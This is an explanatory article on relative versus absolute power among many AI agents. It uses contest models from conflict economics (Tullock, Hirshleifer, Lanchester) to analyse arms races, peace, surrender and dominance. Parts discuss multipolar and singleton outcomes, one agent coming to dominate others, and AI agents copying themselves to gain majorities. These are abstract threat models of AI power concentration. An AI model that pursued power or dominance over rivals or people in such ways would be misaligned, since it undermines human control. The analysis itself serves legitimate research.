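# Relative and absolute power among many advanced AI agents

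## What relative and absolute power mean when there are many agents

Relative power is an agent's resources or capability compared with those of its rivals. Absolute power is what the agent can do or destroy, regardless of what its rivals have. Economists and scholars of international relations have long argued about which of the two settles conflicts. The same argument now recurs in work on artificial intelligence (AI), where many highly capable systems with comparable resources may come to coexist.

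Suppose ten AI agents each hold a tenth of the world's computing power and have 10 units of capability, 100 in all. If every agent becomes a thousand times more capable, each has 10,000 units out of 100,000. That is still a tenth, so their relative power hasn't changed. But their absolute power has grown, and each can do things that none of them could do before. If one of those things is making a lethal pathogen, each of the ten agents can now do it.

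Suppose instead that only one agent becomes a thousand times more capable while the other nine stay the same. It now holds 10,000 of the 10,090 units, or 99.1 percent, and each of the others holds about 0.1 percent. The nine have kept their absolute power, so they can still do whatever they could do before unless the tenth interferes, but they have lost almost all of their relative power.

A single number for "capability" is a simplification. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets in which AI agents trade, points out that more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of the same resources, so ten agents with equal hardware could still be unequal. "Absolute" power here does not mean "total" power, though *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the word that way. It describes a roomful of people who each could bring about any possible outcome,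 given how the others are actually disposed to act. Everyone in the room has this power at once, so even total power need not be scarce.

### Share, ratio, difference and rank

The choice of how to measure relative power hardly matters among ten equal agents, but it matters a good deal when they are unequal. Suppose agent A holds 20 units, agent B holds 16, and the other eight hold 8 each, which again makes 100. We can then measure A's lead as a share (20 percent of the total), a ratio (1.25 times what B has), a difference (4 units more than B) or a rank (first). When the agents' holdings change, some of these measures can change while others stay the same.

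| | A holds | B holds | A's share | A ÷ B | A − B | A's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20 | 16 | 20% | 1.25 | 4 | 1st |
| Everyone's holdings × 1,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 20% | 1.25 | 4,000 | 1st |
| Everyone gains 1,000 units | 1,020 | 1,016 | 10.1% | 1.004 | 4 | 1st |
| Only A's holdings × 1,000 | 20,000 | 16 | 99.6% | 1,250 | 19,984 | 1st |

Rank stays the same in every row, including the last, where A has almost everything. Share and ratio agree in all four rows, but they diverge when new agents join. If a hundred small agents with 1 unit each join the original ten, A's share halves to 10 percent while its ratio to B stays at 1.25.

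A deal can raise an agent's share of total power while lowering its rank. Suppose A has 20 of 100 units, the most of any agent, and B has 16. They start a joint project that gives A 5 units and B 10. A's share rises to 21.7 percent (25 of 115 units), but A falls to second place because B now has 26. Whether A's relative power has risen or fallen depends on whether it is measured by share or by rank.

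An agent's relative power also depends on which resources matter. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a firm that goes overnight from owning 0.01 percent of the world's resources to owning 90 percent, because the kind of resource it holds has become the one that matters. The firm's relative power rises nine thousandfold even though it has not acquired anything. Christiano thought this was not too likely.

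An agent's final share also depends on its starting share. If an agent with share s grows by a factor g while the others don't grow, its share becomes gs / (gs + 1 − s). For one of the ten equal agents, a factor of 1,000 gives the 99.1 percent above. For an agent that starts with a hundred-thousandth of the total, the same factor gives about 1 percent. Christiano similarly argued that an AI project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold increase in its productivity.

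### Scale invariance

An outcome depends only on relative power if multiplying every agent's resources by the same number never changes it. Such an outcome is scale invariant, and only the agents' shares, ratios or ranks can affect it.

The rules "the agent with the most units wins" and "any group with more than half of the units can overrule the rest" depend only on relative power, so they give the same outcome when every agent's units are multiplied by the same factor. The rule "any agent with more than 5,000 units can build a weapon that kills everyone" depends on absolute power. If ten agents have 10 units each, none of them can build the weapon, but after a thousandfold increase all of them can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) gives a similar case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Biotechnology might mature to a point where engineering a destructive microorganism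 is cheap and protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. The danger would then depend on how many independent actors had reached that point, even if they had all reached it together.

The rule "an agent wins once it leads by 1,000 units" fails the test, even though it compares agents with one another and so is about relative power in the ordinary sense. A leads B by 4 units before the multiplication and by 4,000 after it, so A wins only after it. The rule depends on absolute power because a lead of 1,000 units is an absolute amount. It therefore matters a great deal whether a contest success function, the formula economists use to turn the resources each side commits into its chance of winning, is based on ratios or differences.

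One also has to decide what stays fixed. The test multiplies the agents' resources but not the size of the Earth, the dose of a poison that kills a human, or the price of a weapon. If the price of the weapon also rose a thousandfold, the weapon rule would pass the test.

### What an agent has and what it wants

None of this describes the agents' goals. In a research post on power in games with several players, Jacob Stavrianos describes power as roughly the "ability to achieve a wide variety of goals". By that definition, two agents can have the same power and use it quite differently.

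Suppose one of the ten equal agents wants 50 units and no more, while another wants half of everything. With 10 units each, both fall short, and either could get what it wants by taking everything from four others. After everyone's resources grow a thousandfold, the first agent has two hundred times what it wants and no reason to attack anyone. The second still has a tenth of the total and still wants half. Relative power is unchanged, but the first agent is no longer a threat. An outcome can therefore fail the scale test because of what agents want, even when no weapon requires a fixed amount of resources.

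*The value of moral diversity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, builds a similar contrast into a model of who gets the resources of outer space. "Easygoers" value each extra resource less than the last. They want the Milky Way full of flourishing humans and care little about what happens beyond it. "Rivals" value resources linearly, so a second galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. In an auction, the easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap for those who want them.

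Having diminishing returns to resources is different from having enough. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that they would, for example, take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent that values money linearly prefers the gamble, which is worth $50 on average. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money prefers the certain sum, because √40 is about 6.3 and half of √100 is 5. The square-root agent would make the same choice if both sums were a thousand times larger, because its risk aversion is scale invariant. The behaviour of an agent that wants 50 units and no more does change with scale.

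The deals agents will accept also depend on what they want. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* predicts that automation will increase the gains from cooperation so much that more deals will look attractive for their absolute benefits, "even if their relative upside is low". This holds for agents that care about how much they have, but in the joint project above, an agent A that cared only about staying ahead of B would turn down 5 free units.

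### Nash equilibrium and constant-sum games

Most models in this field use a Nash equilibrium to work out what agents will do from what they have and want. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

Suppose agents C and D hold 10 units each, and each decides whether to raid the other. A raid uses up 2 of the raider's units. If only one agent raids, it takes half of the other's 10 units. If both raid, neither takes anything and each is left with 8 units.

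| | Units (C, D) | Shares (C, D) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither raids | 10, 10 | 50%, 50% |
| Only C raids | 13, 5 | 72%, 28% |
| Only D raids | 5, 13 | 28%, 72% |
| Both raid | 8, 8 | 50%, 50% |

Suppose both agents want as many units as possible. If D stays at home, C gets 13 by raiding and 10 by not raiding. If D raids, C gets 8 by raiding and 5 by not raiding. C does better by raiding either way, and so does D. "Both raid" is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. Here each agent gets 8 units, when each would have had 10 if neither had raided.

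In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Stavrianos uses chess as an example, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a draw counting as a win for Black. The scores always add up to zero, so the players have nothing to bargain over.

The raiding game is not constant-sum if the agents care about units, since the units add up to 20, 18 or 16 depending on who raids. If C and D instead care only about their shares, the same raids with the same costs become a constant-sum game, because shares always add up to 100 percent. Both agents still raid, but mutual raiding now leaves each with the same 50 percent it would have had in peace, so neither is worse off by its own measure and neither would gain from a peace treaty. The units lost to raiding matter only to someone who cares about absolute amounts.

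Scale matters because a raid uses up a fixed number of units. If that number rises to 6, agents that care about units don't raid, since a lone raider would end up with 9 units instead of 10. If holdings then grow a thousandfold while a raid still uses up 6 units, a lone raider ends up with 14,994 instead of 10,000, and both agents raid again. The peace depended on the absolute amount an attack used up, which became trivial as holdings grew. Agents that care only about shares raid in both cases, because even at the old scale a lone raider that drops to 9 units leaves its victim with 5.

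### Singletons, multipolar outcomes and AI agents

In the AI literature, the question goes back to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. The definition is relative in one sense, because a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

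Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts a singleton with a multipolar outcome, in which several agents hold significant power and none can dictate to the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, notes that an analyst mostly needs to know what a singleton wants, but with many agents also needs to know how they interact. Relative and absolute power can diverge in those interactions. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on which of the two futures to expect, separates an oligopoly of a few AIs, which can be studied with game theory, from a world of almost infinitely many, which calls for the population models of economics and evolution. Writers disagree about whether either kind of multipolar outcome would last.

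Much of the theory of relative and absolute power is about states and firms, but AI agents differ from them in two ways that affect how power is measured. The first is that AI agents are easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of instances because software is easy to duplicate. A state needs a generation to raise more citizens, but an AI agent could copy itself in an afternoon. Suppose ten agents each have 10 units of computing power, and one of them divides its units among ten copies of itself. The copies are now a majority of the nineteen agents, but together they still have only a tenth of the computing power.

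Whether ten copies of an agent count as ten agents or as one depends on whether they act together. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's summary of an earlier chapter of the book, lists well-aligned goals among the advantages that duplication could bring. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a 2015 workshop, raises the related political concern that one vote per person may be unstable once anyone with resources can quickly and cheaply turn them into voters.

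The other difference is the speed of growth. Developers often describe a lead in AI as a lag, the number of months by which the next project trails the front-runner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who model how many superintelligences to expect, also measure the leader's head start in time. The faster capability doubles, the larger the capability gap a given lag produces. If both projects follow the same curve, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2^(lag / doubling time). With a six-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week.

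*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* therefore says a runaway lead requires a doubling time much shorter than the lag between the two projects. It leans weakly against expecting that, since training a successor now commonly takes three to six months and the supply of chips and electricity grows over months and years. If both projects keep doubling at the same pace, the lag and the ratio between them stay the same, while the difference in units doubles every time they do. Whether the front-runner is pulling away then depends on whether ratios or differences decide a conflict.

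## How contests turn resources into shares (1980 to 1989)

Suppose one AI project stays twice as capable as its rival as both grow, from 20 units against 10 to 640 against 320. One standard formula for conflict gives the leader a 0.67 chance of winning throughout, while another gives it a chance that starts at 0.60 and ends above 0.99999. Economists developed both formulas in the 1980s to model lobbying, lawsuits and wars, and much of the later theory of conflict uses one or the other.

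### The ratio form and the difference form

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the ratio form in 1980. He was studying rent-seeking, the effort people put into winning something valuable, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing it. If n agents commit efforts C₁ to Cₙ, agent i's success is

pᵢ = Cᵢᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ + … + Cₙᵐ)

"Success" can mean the agent's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize. When m = 1, success equals the agent's share of everyone's effort, so 120 units against 100 give 120/220, or about 0.545.

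The parameter m sets the decisiveness of the contest. With m = 3, the same 120 units give a share of 0.633, and with m = 10 they give 0.861. The value of m also determines whether returns to extra effort rise or fall. If m is 1 or less, each further unit adds less than the one before. If m is 3 and the rival commits 100 units, each further unit adds more than the one before up to about 79 units, and less after that.

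Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that Tullock's formula was only one of two natural families. In the other, success depends on the difference between efforts:

pᵢ = exp(kCᵢ) / (exp(kC₁) + exp(kC₂) + … + exp(kCₙ))

For two agents this reduces to p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁))), an S-shaped curve called the logistic, where k is the decisiveness. With k = 0.04, a lead of about 17 units doubles an agent's odds, whether the rival has 20 units or 20,000.

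| Efforts | First agent's success, ratio form (m = 1) | First agent's success, difference form (k = 0.04) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 against 100 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
| 1,200 against 1,000 | 0.545 | 0.9997 |
| 1,120 against 1,100 | 0.505 | 0.690 |
| 0 against 100 | 0 | 0.018 |

The ratio form is scale invariant because multiplying both efforts by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, which leaves the shares unchanged. In the difference form, shares depend on the size of the lead, so they change when the lead grows from 20 units to 200. The same contrast appears with ten agents. If one commits 120 units and the other nine commit 100 each, the first gets 11.8 percent in the ratio form and 19.8 percent in the difference form. If everyone's effort then grows tenfold, the first agent still gets 11.8 percent in the ratio form but gets 99.7 percent in the difference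 form.

The second row of the table describes agents that really do commit ten times as much, in a contest where a one-unit lead has the same effect as before. Merely changing the units would leave every result the same, because k is an amount per unit of effort, and someone who counts effort in cents instead of dollars has to divide k by 100.

The two forms are also more closely related than they look. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contest Functions* that the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithms of the efforts. If we measure capability in doublings, a project twice as capable as its rival always leads by one doubling, and the ratio form depends only on that lead.

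### Lanchester's law

Military analysts had a ratio model long before Tullock. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations in which each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing at it. If the units are equally good, the difference between the squares of the two forces' sizes stays constant throughout the battle. A force of 120 that destroys a force of 100 therefore has √(120² − 100²), or about 66, units left. A force of 1,200 that destroys a force of 1,000 has about 663 left, which is the same fraction, because the law is scale invariant.

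In Lanchester's equations, the larger force always wins, after an adjustment for quality. Hirshleifer therefore treats Lanchester's law as the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity, where success jumps from 0 to 1 once a side gets ahead. The difference form has the same limit as k goes to infinity. In the difference form, multiplying every effort by ten has the same effect on success as multiplying k by ten, so as the forces scale up, the contest becomes more like Lanchester's, where success depends only on which side is ahead.

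With more than two agents, the outcome under Lanchester's law also depends on who fights at the same time. A force of 100 loses to a force of 120. But if the 120 units arrive as two groups of 60, the force of 100 beats the first group with 80 units left and the second with about 53 left. Similarly, ten agents that together outnumber an eleventh can lose to it if they fight it one at a time.

### What each form assumes

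Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which assumptions lead to the ratio form and which lead to the difference form. Both require that contestants with equal efforts have equal chances, that an agent's chance rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals', and that a contest between any two agents depends only on those two agents' efforts. The ratio form also requires scale invariance, while the difference form instead requires that adding the same amount to every agent's effort leaves their chances unchanged. Chakravarty and Maharaj (2014), in *New contest success functions*, call this second property translation invariance and describe a wider family of functions that mixes it with scale invariance.

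Both assumptions are hard to believe if taken literally over a wide range. The ratio form implies that 12 drones against 10 have the same odds as 12 million against 10 million, and the difference form implies that 20 units against none have the same odds as 1,020 against 1,000.

With many agents, the assumption about third parties may be the most doubtful. Suppose A commits 60 units, B 40 and C 100. With m = 1, their chances of winning are 30, 20 and 50 percent. If C withdraws, A and B have chances of 60 and 40 percent, so A's chance is still one and a half times B's. That is reasonable if C was fighting both equally, but wrong if C was mostly attacking A or was allied with B. Jia and colleagues report some empirical evidence that the assumption fails in many real contests.

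The difference form has a related problem when agents can copy themselves. Suppose one of the ten agents with 10 units each splits into ten copies with 1 unit each. In the ratio form with m = 1, the copies together still get 10 percent. With m = 2 they get only 1.1 percent, because small efforts count for disproportionately little. In the difference form with k = 0.04 they get 43.7 percent, because every contestant gets a share even if it commits almost nothing. It is hard to believe that an agent could more than quadruple its share just by splitting up, so anyone applying the difference form to software first has to decide what counts as a single agent.

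A more concrete way to choose between the forms is to ask how luck affects performance. Jia and colleagues review models in which each side's performance is its effort modified by chance, and the better performance wins. If luck is added to effort and has a particular bell-like distribution, the result is the difference form. If luck multiplies effort, again with a particular distribution, the result is the ratio form. The choice therefore depends on whether the effect of luck grows with the size of the forces. A lucky shot that destroys five units matters less as armies grow, which favours the difference form. A design flaw that halves the effectiveness of every unit matters just as much to a large army as to a small one, which favours the ratio form. If each unit has its own independent luck, the result falls between the two forms, because the total luck grows, but more slowly than the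 army.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to fit wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors, in which the loser need not lose everything. He also thought that a little extra force matters most when the sides are nearly equal. Of the two, only the difference form has this property, because its curve is steepest at equal efforts. Under the ratio form with m = 3 and a rival at 100 units, going from 90 to 100 adds 0.078 to an agent's success, while going from 100 to 110 adds 0.071.

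Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proves that a smooth function that treats both sides alike cannot both be scale-invariant and have returns that rise right up to equality and fall beyond it. The reason is that adding ten units to 90 is a larger proportional increase than adding ten to 100.

### What equal agents spend in the ratio form

So far the efforts have been given. Tullock's question was how much agents would choose to spend. Suppose n equal agents compete for a prize worth 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and m = 1. An agent that spends C while the others together spend R nets 100 × C / (C + R) − C. It does best where one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs, which means 100 × R / (C + R)² = 1. Since the agents are equal, R is (n − 1)C, and each agent spends

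C = 100 × (n − 1) / n²

| Agents | Each spends | All spend | Each nets | Each would net if nobody spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

In every row, the agents are equal and get equal shares of the prize. But two agents together waste half of the prize, and ten waste nine-tenths of it. If the ten had agreed not to fight, each would have come away with ten times as much, but an observer who tracked only relative power would see 10 percent each in both cases.

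Scale doesn't matter here. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, ten agents spend 90 each and net 10 each, so they still waste nine-tenths of the prize. If every agent's effort becomes a thousand times as effective, the thousand cancels out of the formula and they spend the same amount as before. Absolute power has no effect on the outcome as long as the agents have enough resources to fight. In this model, though, the prize is fixed in advance and the agents have no better use for their effort. Hirshleifer noted both limits, and his later work on the choice between fighting and producing removes them.

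Higher decisiveness can lead identical agents to end up in different positions. With m = 1.5, by the same calculation, each of two agents spends 37.5, for a net gain of 12.5. Each of ten agents would spend 13.5 to win a prize share worth 10, so an agent would do better to spend nothing. In one equilibrium, two of the ten spend 37.5 each and the other eight spend nothing. None of the eight can profit by joining in, because they would spend more than their share of the prize was worth. Ewerhart (2025) studies such cases in *On asymmetric equilibria in rent-seeking contests with strictly increasing returns*.

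Simple formulas like these exist only in special cases, including contests between equal agents, contests between two agents, and contests with m = 1. *Solving the n-player Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2026) shows that in general no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots gives the agents' efforts, chances of winning or payoffs, though researchers can still compute them numerically.

### Peace and surrender

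Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form was that peace is never an equilibrium in it. If two agents spend nothing on arms, they split a prize of 100 equally. But if one of them then spends a single cent, its share jumps from 50 to 100 percent. Each therefore has a strong reason to arm, however small the prize.

The ratio form also rules out surrender. If one agent makes no effort, the other wins everything with any positive effort, so it does best to cut its own effort towards zero. But then the first agent could overturn the result with almost no effort, so it has no reason to stay idle. Countries do live in peace and sometimes surrender, which Hirshleifer took as evidence against using the ratio form everywhere.

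In the difference form, when two agents commit equal efforts, one extra unit raises an agent's success by k/4. In Hirshleifer's first numerical example, k is 0.04 and the prize is 100, so the extra unit raises success by 0.01, which is worth 1, exactly what the unit costs. Each further unit adds less, so a larger effort isn't worthwhile either. Both agents therefore spend nothing and get 50 each, twice what each agent nets in Tullock's two-agent contest.

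His second example keeps k at 0.04 but makes the prize worth 400 to one agent and 100 to the other. The first agent spends about 65.8 units and gets 93.3 percent of the prize, for a net gain of about 307. The second spends nothing and gets 6.7 percent, worth about 6.7 to it, and can't do better by fighting back. The agents are equally good at fighting, so their relative power in the contest comes from how much each values the prize.

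Ewerhart worked out the remaining cases for two agents. Peace holds if neither values the prize at more than 4/k, which is 100 in these examples. Above that level there can be surrender, as in Hirshleifer's second example, or an "insurgency". In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps its effort steady, while the weaker side randomly either does nothing or attacks with more effort than the stronger side. If both agents value the prize highly enough and roughly equally, both randomise, which Ewerhart calls war. Ewerhart and Sun (2018), in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, show that two equal agents always have exactly one equilibrium, and that even in war each sometimes spends nothing.

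Ewerhart stresses that a balance of power doesn't guarantee peace by itself. Suppose two equal agents are at peace over a prize of 100, and then a unit of effort becomes ten times as effective for both. Their relative power hasn't changed, but a lead now takes a tenth of the effort it did. The largest prize they will leave alone falls from 100 to 10, so they go to war. In Tullock's contest the same advance would have changed nothing. Ewerhart concludes that better weapons start conflicts more often than they end them, although a large enough advance on one side alone can turn a war into a surrender. More uncertainty about who would win can bring peace, because it lowers k.

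### Why peace is harder to check with ten agents

With two agents, we can check whether peace is an equilibrium by looking only at the first unit of arms, because if it doesn't leave an agent better off, no larger amount will. This doesn't hold with ten agents, where a larger amount can leave an agent better off even if the first unit doesn't.

Suppose ten equal agents are at peace over a prize of 200, with k = 0.04. Each has a 10 percent share, worth 20. The first unit of effort raises an agent's share by k × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.0036, which is worth only 0.72, so arming a little leaves the agent worse off. But if one agent spends C units of effort while the other nine stay idle, its share is exp(0.04C) / (exp(0.04C) + 9), and arming heavily can leave it better off than peace.

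| Lone effort | Success | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 20 |
| 10 | 14.2% | 18.4 |
| 25 | 23.2% | 21.4 |
| 50 | 45.1% | 40.2 |
| 100 | 85.8% | 71.7 |
| 150 | 97.8% | 45.6 |

An effort of 100 raises the agent's payoff from 20 to about 72, so peace isn't an equilibrium. The curve is steepest where an agent's success is 50 percent. Two equal agents start at that point, so their returns to further effort can only fall, while ten equal agents start at 10 percent and have rising returns until their success reaches 50 percent. An agent that tried only small increases in arms would wrongly conclude that arming isn't worthwhile. An outside observer would also be wrong to infer from the failure of small provocations that the peace was secure.

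Peace among ten agents can hold for any prize up to about 127. The first-unit test puts this limit at about 278 because it doesn't take large efforts into account. The true limit is 100 for two agents and about 188 for a hundred, so by this measure more agents make peace a little easier to keep. This is because a lone aggressor has more idle rivals to outweigh, each of which keeps some claim on the prize without spending anything. The comparison assumes that an aggressor acts alone and that nobody can respond later. It also leaves out any power that the winner carries into the next contest.

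If the prize is a little larger than the limit, one agent arms and the rest submit, so in this model one agent can nearly dominate the others even when their resources are nearly equal. With ten agents and a prize of 150, it is an equilibrium for one to spend about 88 units, win 79 percent of the prize and net about 30, while the other nine spend nothing and get 3.5 each. In peace, each of the ten would get 15. None of the nine gains by arming, since it would have to outspend an agent that is already armed. Nothing about the agents determines which one arms, so there are ten such equilibria, and the first agent to commit credibly to arming may become the dominant one.

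Above a prize of about 169, that arrangement also collapses, because a second agent would gain by challenging the first. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun (2024) find this general pattern for any number of agents. When luck matters a lot or moderately, agents don't randomise and at most one is active. When luck matters little, there are many equilibria, in which some agents randomise and others may do nothing. As luck disappears, at least two agents sometimes bid up to the second-highest value any agent puts on the prize, and any others drop out.

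Sun (2025), in *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise*, gives an example with three equal agents. The outcome depends on k times the value of the prize, which Sun sets at 8.12, equivalent to k = 0.04 and a prize of 203. In one equilibrium, two of the agents each spend about 127 units with probability 0.416, about 64 with probability 0.203, and nothing otherwise. The third always spends nothing. About 17 percent of the time, both active agents choose the highest amount and together spend more than the prize is worth. Sun notes that this split into aggressive and passive agents appears even when luck still matters considerably.

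The product of k and the prize also makes absolute scale matter. For ten agents with k = 0.04, a prize of 100 leads to peace, a prize of 150 allows one agent to dominate, and a prize of 200 leads to unpredictable fighting, even though the agents' relative strength stays the same. In Tullock's contest with m = 1, multiplying the prize only multiplies the amounts spent.

### Telling the forms apart

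Data from a narrow range of sizes can't easily show which form is right, because the two give almost the same answers there. Suppose the rival commits 100 units. A ratio form with m = 4 gives an agent with 120 units a 0.675 chance of winning, and a difference form with k = 0.04 gives it 0.690. At 110 units the figures are 0.594 and 0.599. Telling the forms apart would take thousands of recorded fights of this size. At 1,200 units against 1,000, the ratio form still gives 0.675, but the difference form gives 0.9997. If the ratio form were right, the weaker side would win about a third of the time, so ten such fights would probably be enough to tell.

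The most useful evidence therefore comes from contests with similar resource ratios but very different sizes. Fights in which one side commits nothing are also informative, because under the ratio form that side must lose everything. Hwang (2012), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, constructed a family of functions that includes both forms as special cases. Researchers can use it to estimate which function fits a given kind of conflict instead of picking one form in advance.

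Attempts to distinguish these curves using real data have mostly been inconclusive. Jia and colleagues describe studies from the 1960s that compared the logistic curve with a similar one based on the normal distribution and reached opposite conclusions. A later analysis of the 1986 National League baseball season found hardly any difference between the two. Jia and colleagues consider the ratio form practically indistinguishable from both in the data.

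Researchers can't observe effort directly. Studies of war use numbers of troops or casualties as stand-ins, but these leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Effort also changes with how the contest is going. In a study of professional basketball, Jia excluded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also excluded games from the last weeks of the regular season, when some teams already know where they will finish and try less hard.

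Contests between AI agents could avoid some of these problems. An experimenter can give each side an exact budget of computing power, run the same contest hundreds of times, and then repeat it with both budgets multiplied by ten. If the weaker side wins as often as before, the odds in that contest depend on relative power, at least over that range. If it wins far less often, the absolute size of the lead matters too.

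## Fighting or producing when nobody enforces property (1991 to 2005)

Tullock's contest takes the prize as given, but in most conflicts somebody has to produce what the agents fight over, and effort put into fighting produces nothing. The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and fighting in 1954. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) note in *Economics of Conflict* that his work had little influence until Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject decades later.

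"Fighting" in these models includes lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns as well as wars. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, compares it to tripping up an opponent in a race instead of running faster. The models also assume anarchy, meaning that no court or police force enforces property or contracts, so agents keep only what they can defend.

### Two agents and a common pool

Suppose two agents hold R₁ and R₂ units of resources, 100 in all. Each divides its units between fighting (G) and production, and each unit in production makes one unit of output. As in *The Paradox of Power*, all output goes into a common pool that either side can capture. If the ratio form with m = 1 divides the pool, agent 1's income is

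U₁ = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) × (100 − G₁ − G₂)

When agent 1 moves one more unit into fighting, its share of the pool rises by G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)². But the pool shrinks by one unit, and agent 1 loses its share of that unit. It does best where the gain equals the loss. If S stands for G₁ + G₂, that means

G₂ × (100 − S) = G₁ × S

Agent 2's condition is the same with G₁ and G₂ swapped. Both conditions can hold only if G₁ = G₂, which gives 100 − S = S. Each agent therefore puts 25 units into fighting, for a total of 50. The agents put the other 50 units into production, and each gets 25.

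Only the sum of R₁ and R₂ matters here. If the agents start with 75 and 25 units, the richer one uses 25 for fighting and produces 50, while the poorer one uses all 25 for fighting and produces nothing. They then split the 50 equally, so each ends up with 25 even though one started with three times the resources of the other.

Poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power*. In the model, an agent that gets half of the pool loses half a unit for each unit it doesn't produce, whether it is rich or poor. Both agents therefore want to put the same amount into fighting, which is a third of the richer agent's resources and all of the poorer agent's.

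Hirshleifer's examples include the Vietnam War and the poor nomadic tribes that preyed on wealthy cities. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

Despite the paradox, an agent in this model gains from anarchy only if it starts with less than a quarter of all resources. If property were secure, the agents with 75 and 25 units would produce and keep those amounts. Under anarchy, the first loses 50 and the second breaks even. If they had started with 60 and 40, both would have been worse off under anarchy.

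### When an advantage in resources pays

The two agents can fight equally hard only if the poorer one has enough resources to do so. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* shows that, with m = 1, it does until the richer agent has three times as much. With 90 and 10 units, the poorer agent would like to put more than 10 units into fighting but can't, so it puts in all 10. If S is total fighting, the richer agent's condition becomes 10 × (100 − S) = (S − 10) × S, which simplifies to S² = 1,000. Total fighting is therefore about 31.6 units, of which the richer agent contributes about 21.6.

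| Resources | Spent on fighting | Output | Incomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 75 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 90 and 10 | 21.6 and 10 | 68.4 | 46.8 and 21.6 |
| 99 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 90 | 81 and 9 |

A ninefold advantage in resources now gives the richer agent 2.2 times the poorer agent's income, and a 99-fold advantage gives it nine times as much. Hirshleifer called it the weak form of the paradox when the gap narrows and the strong form when it disappears. Total output is also higher when resources are very unequal, because the poorer agent can fight only weakly and the richer one needs few resources to beat it.

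High decisiveness can remove even the weak form. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition for equal fighting is that the richer agent has no more than (m + 2) / m times as much as the poorer one. That limit is 3 when m = 1, but only 1.5 when m = 4. A poor agent that has reached its limit also loses more from being outspent when m is higher. With resources of 75 and 25, the results are:

| Decisiveness | Spent on fighting | Incomes | Ratio of incomes |
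| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 1 |
| m = 2 | 32.2 and 25 | 26.7 and 16.1 | 1.7 |
| m = 4 | 34.6 and 25 | 31.7 and 8.7 | 3.7 |

When m is above about 3.4, the richer agent's income advantage is greater than its threefold advantage in resources. But even when m = 4, it ends up with less than half of the 75 units it could have produced in safety.

The strong form also assumes that agents are indifferent to risk and that their outputs can replace one another. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that if either assumption fails, the agent with more resources is generally more likely to win.

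### Why better producers can lose ground

Differences in productivity have a stranger effect than differences in resources, because the more productive agent can end up with less. Suppose both agents hold 50 units of resources, but agent 1 learns to make four units of output from each. Agent 1 now gives up more output than agent 2 for each unit it puts into fighting, so it fights less. It puts 20.8 units into fighting, while agent 2 puts in 41.7. Total output is 125, of which agent 1 gets 41.7 and agent 2 gets 83.3.

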